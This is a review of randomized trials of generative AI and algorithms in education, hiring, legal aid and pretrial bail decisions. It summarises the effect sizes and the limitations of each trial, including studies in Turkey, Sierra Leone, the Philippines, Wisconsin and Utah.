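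An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the scores. The table below adds the estimated effects to the control arm's average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.19 SD. The standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 30% lower, so the harm is fairly well established but its size is uncertain. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores, with a 95% interval from about 9% lower to 7% higher. Both tutors would have appeared to help students if the researchers had looked only at practice scores.

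The students didn't notice the problem either. In surveys after the sessions, those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than they would have without it. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, although they scored about the same as the control arm.

The evidence suggests that exam scores fell because students copied GPT Base's answers and missed the practice, rather than because it taught them wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. Where its reasoning was often wrong, students in the GPT Base arm did worse on the practice problem, but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. The message they sent most often was "What is the answer?"

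The researchers did not randomize which problems GPT-4 got wrong, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. But the explanation affects what we should expect from newer models, which make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Better models would largely remove the harm if wrong answers caused it, but if the cause was copying, they would raise practice scores even further without helping students in the exam.

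The result is a failure of skill formation rather than deskilling, because students were still learning the material. It is also short-term, since each exam was in the same session as the practice. In Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, points out that they tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions and that long-term learning needs much more research. Research centers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School paid for the trial.

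### Ordinary ChatGPT can also help

An ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment, funded by Middlebury College in the United States, with 211 of the college's undergraduates. Students had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Half of the computer labs allowed AI and provided ChatGPT, and the other half prohibited AI. All students then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

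Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher a week later, although the interval for the second result just includes zero. Cheating may explain some of the first gain. More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules during that test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody reported or observed any violations in the second session.

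In this laboratory experiment, scores affected students' pay rather than their grades, so students may have used ChatGPT differently than they would for homework. The task also differed from the one in Turkey. The Turkish exam closely matched the practice problems, so working through those problems prepared students much better than copying answers did. The undergraduates had to understand a new subject, and they most often asked ChatGPT to explain a concept.

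Contractor and Reyes also compared students by how they had used ChatGPT. Those who had it write for them submitted much better essays in the first session, but a week later their advantage was gone. Those who used it for explanations kept most of their gain on the test. This fits the Turkish result, but the students chose how to use the AI, and those who let it write may already have been less interested in the topic. Judging from the percentages in the paper, only about seven students used it purely to write for them.

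In several other trials that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, students did better work with AI but did not learn more. Young beginners who had an AI write code during training did far better on the exercises (1.67 SD) but scored about the same as those without it on a test immediately afterward. In a programming course in Munich, students with either ChatGPT or a specially designed AI tutor did better on a 90-minute exercise than students without AI, but neither group learned more.

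### AI that works through a human tutor

In two trials, a human tutor mediated between the AI and the student. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes one that Google and the British company Eedi ran at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi's mathematics platform in class for an hour a week. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform provided help.

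The researchers assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to tutoring by chat. Each time a student in the chat group needed help, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or after changing only one or two characters. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful among 3,617 drafts.

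The best measure of learning was whether students could correctly answer the first question of the next unit without help. They succeeded 66.2% of the time after a session with LearnLM, 60.7% after one with a human tutor alone, and 56.2% after a written hint. The difference of 5.5 percentage points between LearnLM and the human tutors has a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers calculate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better, which is encouraging, but there may be no difference. Students with LearnLM fairly clearly did not do much worse than those with human tutors.

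The trial provides little evidence about what LearnLM would do alone, because the tutors rewrote about a quarter of its messages, most often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood or was losing patience. The trial also could not detect harm that builds up over time, since the same student might get LearnLM in one session and a human in the next. If a student gradually became dependent on LearnLM, this would also affect how they did after sessions with a human tutor, so comparing the two kinds of session would not reveal it.

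In the other trial, the AI advised the tutor. According to Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, researchers at Stanford University randomly assigned 1,000 elementary school students to chat with tutors who did or did not have a tool called Tutor CoPilot. The tool suggested three replies, which tutors could use, edit or regenerate. Between March and May 2024, students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was up to 9 points with less experienced or lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool more often asked students to explain their thinking.

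Only the tutors used Tutor CoPilot, so students could not copy answers from it. If the tool weakened anyone's skills, it would be the tutors', which a test of the students' mathematics would not measure. To find out, researchers would have to assess how well the tutors taught after losing access to it.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the education organization Fab AI, reports a larger trial of AI in ordinary lessons, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, chosen at random within each school and grade, used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Guided Learning is a mode of Google's Gemini app that leads students through a problem with questions. The other classes had their usual lessons. Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation supported the work.

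Students in the AI classes scored 0.258 SD higher on a final mathematics test than those in the control classes (interval 0.027 to 0.488). An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the test without knowing which students had used Gemini. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. This estimate is so high for eight weeks because it assumes that students in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. In this trial, the control classes' average score barely changed between the two tests.

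The interval is wide, and the estimate depends partly on adjusting for earlier scores. Without that adjustment, the gain is 0.216 SD and the interval includes zero. The adjustment is reasonable because the AI classes started about 0.17 SD behind. Attrition was low, with 93% of students in the AI classes and 91% in the control classes taking the final test.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional standard deviation in starting score. Grade 8 students gained an estimated 0.35 SD or so, while grade 7 students lost about 0.08 SD. The grade 7 loss was statistically significant, but only 16 grade 7 classes took part, and the usual calculation tends to overstate certainty with so few groups. Google acknowledges that new technology often widens gaps between students.

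The trial tested the AI tutor as part of a package, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the AI. Teachers planned the lessons, students worked in pairs on tablets or computers, and the class discussed the work afterward. A staff member at each school charged the devices and fixed problems. Students rarely tried to get answers directly, according to another Gemini model's analysis of their chats. Such attempts fell from 25% of the conversation in the first week to 6% in the last. Students may have learned to use the tutor properly, or only that it would not give them the answer.

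### When students don't use the tutor

In Sierra Leone, 69% of the students in the AI classes used Gemini for at least the 12 hours the researchers requested. Two American trials had very different results. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) studied an AI reading platform with 174 elementary school students in one district and 181 in another. All were supposed to use it in at least two 30-minute sessions a week, for periods of 14 to 31 weeks. The researchers randomly assigned some students to work with a human helper, who encouraged them and solved technical problems but did not teach reading.

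In the groups without a helper, 39% of students in the first district and 47% in the second never used the platform. The provider recommended 30 minutes a week, but average use was about two minutes in one district and five in the other. Students who used it tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to receive special education, so the platform mostly failed to reach the students who most needed the practice.

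A helper increased use by about one minute a week in the first district, which chance could explain, and by 4.4 minutes in the second. Students with a helper read 71% more stories in the first district and 80% more in the second. But the extra use totaled only about 22 minutes in the first district and 98 minutes in the second over the whole study, and reading scores did not improve. The estimated effects on scores were slightly negative, with uncertainty intervals that included both modest harm and modest benefit. The education funder Accelerate paid for the study, with further support from two foundations.

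These null results provide little evidence about whether the AI teaches reading well, because both arms had the platform and the trials tested only the effect of the helper. Even a comparison with students who had no platform would have provided little evidence, because the platform went mostly unused, and non-use pulls any measured effect, good or bad, toward zero.

### Which design features make the difference?

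The simplest explanation for these results is that AI helps when students still do the thinking. To test this, researchers have to give all students the same AI and randomize how they use it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this. The table shows how much each change in how students used the AI affected their scores on a later test without AI, compared with using it without that change.

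| What the researchers changed | Effect on later test |
|---|---|
| Instructions to withhold answers, plus the correct solution (Turkish mathematics classes) | +0.18 SD |
| A structured series of prompts for students to use (construction engineering) | +0.78 SD |
| Written guidance on using AI to learn | +0.22 SD |
| A requirement to take notes (reading comprehension) | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| A specially designed tutor instead of ChatGPT (programming in Munich) | No clear difference |
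| Written guidance on using AI to learn (Esperanto) | No gain |

Four of the six changes helped. The largest effect comes from a trial with only 95 students in three arms, so the true effect could be much smaller. Written guidance helped in one experiment. In another, it led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but they did no better on the exam.

GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solution, so the Turkish trial does not show which of these features protected students. The analysis of GPT-4's errors suggests that withholding answers mattered more. To settle the question, researchers would need a fourth arm with a chatbot that has the correct solution and gives it to anyone who asks.

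A 12-week chess training program came closer to isolating the effect of on-demand help. Some students received AI tips only at moments the system chose, while others could also ask for help whenever they wanted. Eedi's *Five Things I Learned from Bibi Groot*, an interview with the company's behavioral scientist, reports that students who could ask for help learned less, and that they asked even though they knew it was bad for their learning. But limiting access is not always better. In a laboratory trial in Berlin that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, economics students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students with only the textbook. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes first scored 0.13 SD higher than the textbook group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

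Another feature is the choice of practice problems, which *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested in a five-month Python course with the Taipei city government and two American partner organizations. All students had the same AI tutor, designed not to give away answers. For one group, an algorithm chose each problem based on the student's earlier work, while the other group went through a fixed series from easy to hard.

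Students with personalized problems did better on the final exam. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers equated the difference with six to nine months of schooling, a conversion Chung called "not a perfect estimate." Beginners gained the most, whereas in Sierra Leone stronger students did. The personalized group also spent about twice as long practicing, so the algorithm may have worked mainly by keeping students engaged. The main analysis includes 770 of the 1,047 participants. It excludes those who dropped out or whom the researchers suspected of cheating, among others. If personalized problems affected who dropped out, the comparison could be misleading. Because every student had the tutor, the trial cannot show whether having it was better than having no AI.

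The model behind the tutor could also affect learning, but it is hard to compare many models at once. *StudentBench* (2026) measured learning gains with 13 AI tutors on questions from the GRE, an American graduate school admission test. Among the 285 students with the highest starting mathematics scores, the differences between tutors were not statistically significant.

Eedi and Google DeepMind designed a second trial to test whether an AI tutor does better when it has more information about the student. Eedi's *Launched* describes four arms: written and video lessons, a human tutor, an AI tutor with teaching instructions, and the same AI tutor with information about the student as well. The plan was to follow 1,525 students at 10 schools for 12 weeks and give them a standardized mathematics test, with results due in summer 2026. The Eedi interview, which took place during the trial, instead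 gives 1,200 students and a September date.

A standardized test is a better measure than the next question on the platform. But because a human still approves every message in both AI arms, the trial cannot show whether it would be safe to let the AI work independently and alert a human only when a conversation goes wrong, as Eedi eventually hopes to do.

Twelve weeks may also be too short for effects to appear. An earlier two-year trial of Eedi's platform, which did not test the AI tutor, included 3,448 students at 20 schools. After six months there was no clear difference between students with and without the platform, but after a year the gain was 0.17 SD. Harm could take just as long to appear, and most of the AI trials described here ended within three months.

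## What happens to applicants and employers when AI enters hiring?

Employers have done fairly well in randomized trials of AI interviews. In one trial they hired more people who stayed for at least a month, and in another their finalists seemed more likely to pass the last interview. Some applicants got jobs they would otherwise have missed, but many dropped out when they had to interview with an AI or record their answers. Researchers know little about what happened to the applicants who dropped out or were rejected, because employers have little reason to follow people they don't hire, whereas clinics and schools keep records on the people they serve.

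### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

The largest trial took place at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European firms. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report that it received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three arms:

- In the human arm, a recruiter interviewed the applicant (13,557 applications).
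- In the AI arm, a voice agent conducted the interview, and applicants learned at the start of the call that it was an AI (40,103 applications).
- In the choice arm, applicants could pick either kind of interviewer (13,396 applications).

Recruiters and the voice agent followed the same interview guide, with questions on experience, career goals and working hours. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. In every arm, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to offer the applicant a job, so the trial tested AI only as an interviewer.

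| Share of all applicants who | Human arm | AI arm | Difference in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 1.03 | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 0.99 | 18% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 0.80 | 17% |

The increases of 12%, 18% and 17% are relative to the human arm's rates. In absolute terms, about ten more people in every 1,000 received an offer, ten more started work and eight more were still employed a month later. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these differences (p < 0.001).

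In both arms, about 82% of those who started were still there a month later, so the retention figure reflects more people starting. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, reports that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay. In the paper, that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

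Recruiters may have made more offers because the AI collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. But recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, and they may have been more lenient with applicants they hadn't spoken to. They gave the AI's interviews an average score of 2.01 on a three-point scale and their own 1.90. If they had lowered their standards, the additional hires would probably have left sooner, but there was no sign of that in the first month.

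In their revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They attribute the gains to interviews that were more consistent but still adapted to each applicant. *Hiring heroes*, a blog post by Eightfold, which sells hiring software, reports a retention gain of 16% to 18% for up to four months. The recruitment firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the trial, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm as chief AI economist.

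### How the applicants fared

Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair, although they found the AI less natural to talk to. In the AI arm, 3.30% of those who answered a survey said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% in the human arm (p = 0.02). This reduction of almost half is based on only 62 reports in the AI arm and 22 in the human arm, and just 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it. The question measured how people felt about the interview, not whether men and women with equally good answers were equally likely to get an offer.

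According to the transcripts, 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% because the voice agent failed. The higher offer rate already includes these cases, since Jabarian and Henkel compared everyone assigned to each arm. But some applicants may lose offers even when the average rises. If such interruptions ended the applications of 120 people in every 1,000, about ten of them would have missed out on an offer, based on the human arm's offer rate. The AI arm could still have ten more offers overall if the other 880 applicants received 20 more than they would have with human interviewers.

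Successful applicants also seem to have waited longer. Among those who applied remotely and started a job, the median time from application to first day was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter, although chance could explain the difference (p = 0.06). The AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took longer to decide.

### What a choice of interviewer signals

In the choice arm, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI, perhaps partly because they could talk to it at any time. Those who picked it scored somewhat lower on the language test (3.14 versus 3.37 out of 6) and on the reasoning test (47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100).

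An employer that notices this pattern can use an applicant's choice of interviewer as information about the applicant. Suppose an employer has 1,000 strong and 1,000 weak applicants, and 70% of the strong ones and 85% of the weak ones choose the AI. Then 45% of the people who choose the AI are strong (700 of 1,550), compared with 67% of those who choose a human (300 of 450). A recruiter who knows these figures has a reason to prefer people who chose a human, even when their interviews were equally good. That preference would disadvantage someone who picked the AI only because it could call that evening.

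Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the trial's data to model who gains when applicants choose their interviewer. When firms in the model ignore the choice, they hire more people, including more poor matches, so workers gain and firms lose. When firms take the choice into account and applicants don't realize it, firms and high-ability applicants gain at the expense of low-ability ones. If applicants realize it and choose strategically, low-ability applicants are still worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

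The trial randomized who had a choice, so it provides good evidence of what applicants preferred. The conclusions about who gains and loses are less well supported, because they also depend on the model's assumptions about how firms and applicants behave.

### AI interviews against résumé screening

In the Philippines, an AI interview replaced a human one, whereas *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested AI interviews as an extra step before recruiters chose whom to consider. The trial ran on micro1, an online recruitment platform with which two of the researchers are affiliated. A vacancy for a junior software engineer drew 36,838 applications, and 34,493 applicants remained after the researchers excluded people who had applied more than once.

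In one trial, researchers assigned 8,957 applicants to ordinary screening, in which a recruiter saw each résumé and an automated score for it. They invited the other 25,536 to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview, which produced a report for the recruiter. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group for an interview with a hiring manager, who did not know which group they came from. The manager passed 19 finalists from the AI-interview group (54%) and 12 from the ordinary-screening group (34%).

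The difference of 20 percentage points is a relative increase of 58%, but it amounts to seven people. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 3 points lower to 43 points higher, and the paper's test gives p = 0.149. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points and makes it statistically significant.

Even a precise difference between the two arms would not show how much the interview reports helped, because 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. Recruiters could still have chosen those applicants but chose only from the 25% who did complete it, so recruiters in the two arms were not choosing from comparable groups.

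The pass rate can rise simply because some applicants drop out. Suppose a quarter of applicants are highly motivated, prepare well and have a 50% chance of passing the final interview, while the rest have a 30% chance. A recruiter who picks finalists at random from all applicants gets a pass rate of 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 30%, or 35%. If only the motivated quarter complete the AI interview, a recruiter who picks at random from them gets 50%, a gain of 15 points without anyone reading the interview reports.

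Some evidence supports this kind of selection. Applicants who completed the AI interview had only slightly better résumé scores than those who did not. But five months later, 21.1% of those who had completed and failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16.0% of those who had not completed it. Aka and colleagues think those who completed it were searching harder for work. The AI arm was also much larger, and they calculate that the wider choice of candidates this gave recruiters could have added up to 4.5 percentage points to the pass rate.

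To separate the value of the reports from the effect of dropping out, the researchers ran another experiment with 1,108 people who had all completed an AI interview for one of four technical jobs. They randomized whether the recruiter saw the report. When recruiters saw it, 46% of the finalists passed, compared with 29% when they did not, a difference of 17.5 points (p = 0.034). Dropping out before the interview cannot explain this result, so the reports probably help recruiters choose. However, each recruiter worked in only one arm, so differences in recruiters' skill may have contributed. The 17.5-point difference is similar to the earlier 20-point gain, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that dropping out contributed little to that gain.

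Passing a final interview is only a process measure, since nobody tracked how well these people did the job. The improvement in screening also depended mostly on applicants' work. Aka and colleagues estimate that those who completed the AI interview spent 4,170 hours on it while recruiters saved about 78 hours, or roughly 53 hours of applicants' time for every hour a recruiter saved.

### Which applicants give up, and whom does the AI prefer?

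Dropping out also matters to employers if they lose people they would have wanted. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) made it a main outcome. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did. Another group was asked to do a live video interview with a person, and 68% took part, although this group had only 94 people. Most applicants had to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and only 40% of them did.

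The recorded format put off far more people than the AI did. The researchers told some applicants that an AI would assess their recordings and others that a person would. Completion was about 3 percentage points lower with AI assessment, a difference that chance could explain. In a separate vignette study, 606 people in similar occupations rated recorded interviews as less fair than live ones and expected to face more competition in them.

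Strong applicants gave up about as often as everyone else. Among those with résumé scores in the top quarter, 89% confirmed their interest when that was all they had to do, but only 40% completed a recorded interview. So an employer cannot assume that the applicants it loses are mostly weak.

Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but there was no such gap among people who only had to click a link. The two gaps differ by about 7 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

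The AI's scores favored women. Both the AI and professional recruiters assessed 1,019 completed interviews, and the AI scored women 0.19 SD higher than the recruiters did and men 0.15 SD lower. It also gave Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented minority applicants higher scores than the recruiters did. The share of women on shortlists based on its scores was over 10 percentage points higher. Data from completed interviews alone would have shown this advantage but left out the women who had already dropped out.

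The AI and the recruiters scored applicants differently, so Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later for evidence of which scores were more accurate. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job, moved out of unemployment or held a senior position.

This comparison is observational, and the AI's scores may have predicted success partly because they affected who was hired. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so applicants may have later been assessed by its AI at other employers, where its scores could have affected who got a job.

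### The people an employer does not count

Around 90% of applicants in the Philippine trial received no offer. Some of them might have been good at the job, but only people who are hired can show it. The trial's data on job starts and retention therefore cannot be used to determine whether the AI led recruiters to reject more good applicants of a particular kind.

Trials that randomize applicants leave out people who decide not to apply. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tested how 4,562 jobseekers responded to information about how they would be matched with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would do the matching than among those told that people would, or told nothing about it. This effect is much larger than the 3-point difference in the American interview trial, perhaps because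 applicants in that trial had already chosen to apply.

Trials at a single employer also miss what happens when applicants face the same system at many employers. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same suitable person is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If they use the same system and it makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none would notice a difference. *When AI Becomes a Labor Market Actor* (Hoyt, 2026) describes Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit alleging that Workday's screening software acted as a gatekeeper at many employers and produced discriminatory results. No trial described here could confirm or refute such a claim.

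An employer's results can improve while all these people lose, because the employer needs only enough good candidates to fill its vacancies. At micro1, about 19,000 applicants did not complete the AI interview, but recruiters still found 35 finalists. The pass rate covers only those 35, so it would have been the same whether the other applicants had found better jobs or given up looking.

Better selection can also move jobs from one group to another. When Aka and colleagues ranked applicants by AI score instead of résumé score, the third who gained most averaged 2.7 years of experience, compared with 5.6 for the third who lost most. This may be fair if the résumés were misleading, but when a shortlist has a fixed number of places, each applicant added displaces another. It is less clear whether applicants displaced one another in the Philippines, where recruiters could make an offer to anyone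 who met their standard.

### What the data would have to contain

To detect people who are put off applying, researchers would have to randomize before anyone applies, for example by showing jobseekers different versions of an advertisement. They would need to know how many people saw each version, and enough about those people to tell whether, say, women or experienced workers were more likely to be put off.

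They would also have to follow everyone they assigned, including people who withdrew or were unsuccessful, and compare employment, pay and time spent on applications between the arms. Comparing people who completed an AI interview with those who did not would again mix the interview's effect with differences in motivation. Avery and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for about 80% of their applicants, so follow-up is feasible. But a single application rarely determines whether someone has a job a year later, so even a serious harm to people's chances at one employer would be hard to detect this way.

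To find out whether it turns away good applicants, an employer needs evidence on people it would normally reject. It could give a small random sample of them a full interview with a manager who does not know their scores, or even a trial period in the job. If many did well, the employer would learn that its screening was hurting both applicants and itself.

To measure harm across employers, researchers would need records that follow each applicant from firm to firm and show which version of which screening system each firm used. They could then check whether repeated rejections of the same person are more common than they would be if firms assessed applicants independently and with equal accuracy. Software suppliers may hold much of this information, but a single employer normally has only its own records.

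## What has been tested in legal aid and the courts?

Very little has been tested. No completed trial appears to have measured whether legal aid clients, who cannot afford a lawyer, do better or worse when staff use AI. This is surprising, because courts record how cases end. Researchers have mostly asked legal aid workers for their opinions or graded law students on exercises. The completed trials that followed the people affected tested a simple risk score for judges.

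Many legal aid organizations have adopted AI despite the lack of evidence. In a survey covered by LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025), 74% were already using it.

### What legal aid workers report

For *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people up to two months of access to paid AI tools, including GPT-4 and CoCounsel, an assistant for legal work. Afterward, 90% reported higher productivity and 75% said they intended to keep using such tools. According to Law360, a legal news service, only about a quarter reported a medium to high increase in productivity.

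Everyone in the study had the AI tools, so the 90% figure does not measure the effect of AI against a control group. Chien and Kim randomized who received extra support, which they called "concierge" service: office hours, individual assistance and examples of how colleagues used AI. Of those who received it, 88% reported positive effects from the tools, compared with 62% of the others. If the two arms were about equal in size and everyone answered, the 95% confidence interval for this difference of 26 percentage points would run from roughly 9 to 43.

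So the support probably made people more satisfied with AI, but satisfaction is self-reported, and nobody compared the clients' cases. These percentages also exclude people who quit before the final survey. If a fifth of the participants had left because the tools didn't help them, a 90% success rate among the rest would be only 72% of those who started.

Women were much less likely than men to use AI before the study, but by the end the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable. This comparison over time was not randomized, and with 91 participants the study could have missed a sizable gap. Participants mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks, such as summaries and first drafts, so the study provides little evidence about riskier uses.

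A British trial of Caddy, an AI assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, included a control group without AI. Citizens Advice is a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales. Caddy drafts an answer to an adviser's question, and a supervisor checks it before the adviser uses it. According to Stanford Legal Design Lab, the pilot ran for four to six weeks at six offices.

*Caddy*, a UK government page about the AI assistant, reports that advisers who had it were 1.5 times more likely to resolve clients' issues. But UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* makes clear that they were more likely to say they could resolve them. Supervisors approved 80% of the assistant's drafts without changes, which is encouraging, but a wrong answer that a supervisor missed would count as a success. Planting errors in some drafts would show how often supervisors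 miss them.

### Speed, quality and invented citations

Experiments with law students provide better evidence of how AI affects legal work, because the students do some of the work without AI. These are vignette studies, in which no client depends on the result. The earliest, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

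*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two later tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each of 127 students completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analyzing a complaint, two without AI and two with each tool (Michigan Law, 2025). The researchers randomized which tool went with which task. Because every student worked under all three conditions, differences in ability could not easily distort the comparison.

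Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. At equal quality, gains of that size would cut an hour-long task to between 26 and 40 minutes. OpenAI and Vincent AI's owner provided free access but no funding.

Vincent AI did not lead students to include more invented material, such as citations to nonexistent cases. But an experiment of this size can easily miss a rare error. The students produced about 254 pieces of work with each tool. If a tool caused an invented citation in one document out of 200, there would be a 28% chance of seeing none in 254. At that rate, a legal aid office that files thousands of documents a year would still encounter the problem regularly.

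*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, a 2026 experiment by Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, also examined what students could do after losing access to AI. About 100 law students took part, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI notes that one group had AI from the start and the other only for final editing. Students first wrote a memo summarizing the law from a package of legal materials. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the average student without AI ranked at the 25th percentile for quality and the average student with it at the 71st.

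The students then took a comprehension test without AI, and the two groups did about equally well, averaging 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers. Those who had written the memo with AI were also better at applying the law in a later task without it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the memo, so AI may have helped by giving students better material to work from, without improving their legal reasoning. The adjusted comparison is not a randomized one, however, because AI itself affected the memos. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) adds that the effects of sustained reliance on AI remain uncertain.

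### A risk score for judges

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment is a score meant to inform such decisions. It is calculated from age and criminal history by a simple formula, not a language model, and a second formula turns it into a recommendation.

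*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a field trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The three outcomes were whether the person missed a court date, engaged in new criminal activity, or engaged in new violent criminal activity. The preliminary data, from the first year of the trial, cover 1,891 people.

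| | Without the score (943 people) | With the score (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily explain all these differences. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which analyzes updated data, shows that individual decisions did change with the score. The overall rate of signature bonds stayed nearly the same because these changes canceled out. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the score and 69.9% without it. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge required it in 52% of cases with the score and 43% without. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge accepted one in 89% of cases with the score and 85% without.

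To tell whether the changes were improvements, researchers must count two kinds of error: accepting a signature bond from someone who then commits a crime, and requiring bail from someone who would not have committed one. Unnecessary bail cannot be observed directly, because nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond. But randomization gives both arms about the same share of people who would not have committed a crime. If more of them get a signature bond in one arm, fewer face unnecessary bail there.

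In the preliminary data, 53.1% of people with the score got a signature bond and did not engage in new criminal activity, compared with 52.4% without it, which implies 0.7 percentage points less unnecessary bail. The share who got a signature bond and did engage in new criminal activity was also 1.1 points lower with the score. Together, these differences amount to just under 2 points fewer errors, but a rough 95% interval runs from 9 points fewer to 6 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement.

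They also calculated what would have happened if the judge had followed every recommendation. The recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions, so more people would have faced unnecessary bail. Replacing the judge with a language model would also have made decisions less accurate, although no court used one and current models are much more capable than those available at the time.

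The score may have influenced decisions more than the trial measured, because the same judge decided cases in both arms and could have applied lessons from the scores to cases without them.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 first arrests from a newer trial of the same score in four Utah counties, which had a clearer result. Judges released 23.6% of people without cash bail when they had the score and 18.3% when they did not. The counts imply a 95% interval of about 4 to 7 percentage points for this difference.

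The score raised judges' agreement with the recommendation by similar amounts in both places, 5.6 points in Dane County and roughly 6 in Utah. But Utah judges were usually harsher than the recommendation, so following it more often meant requiring bail less often. They also decided from written files without a hearing. A trial in one court therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the same tool will make another court more lenient.

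The Utah figures also imply that 17.1% of people in the arm with the score engaged in new criminal activity within two years, compared with 16.3% in the other arm. The interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 points lower to 2.3 points higher, so the data neither establish nor rule out a small harm to public safety. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid to develop the score, helped fund both studies.

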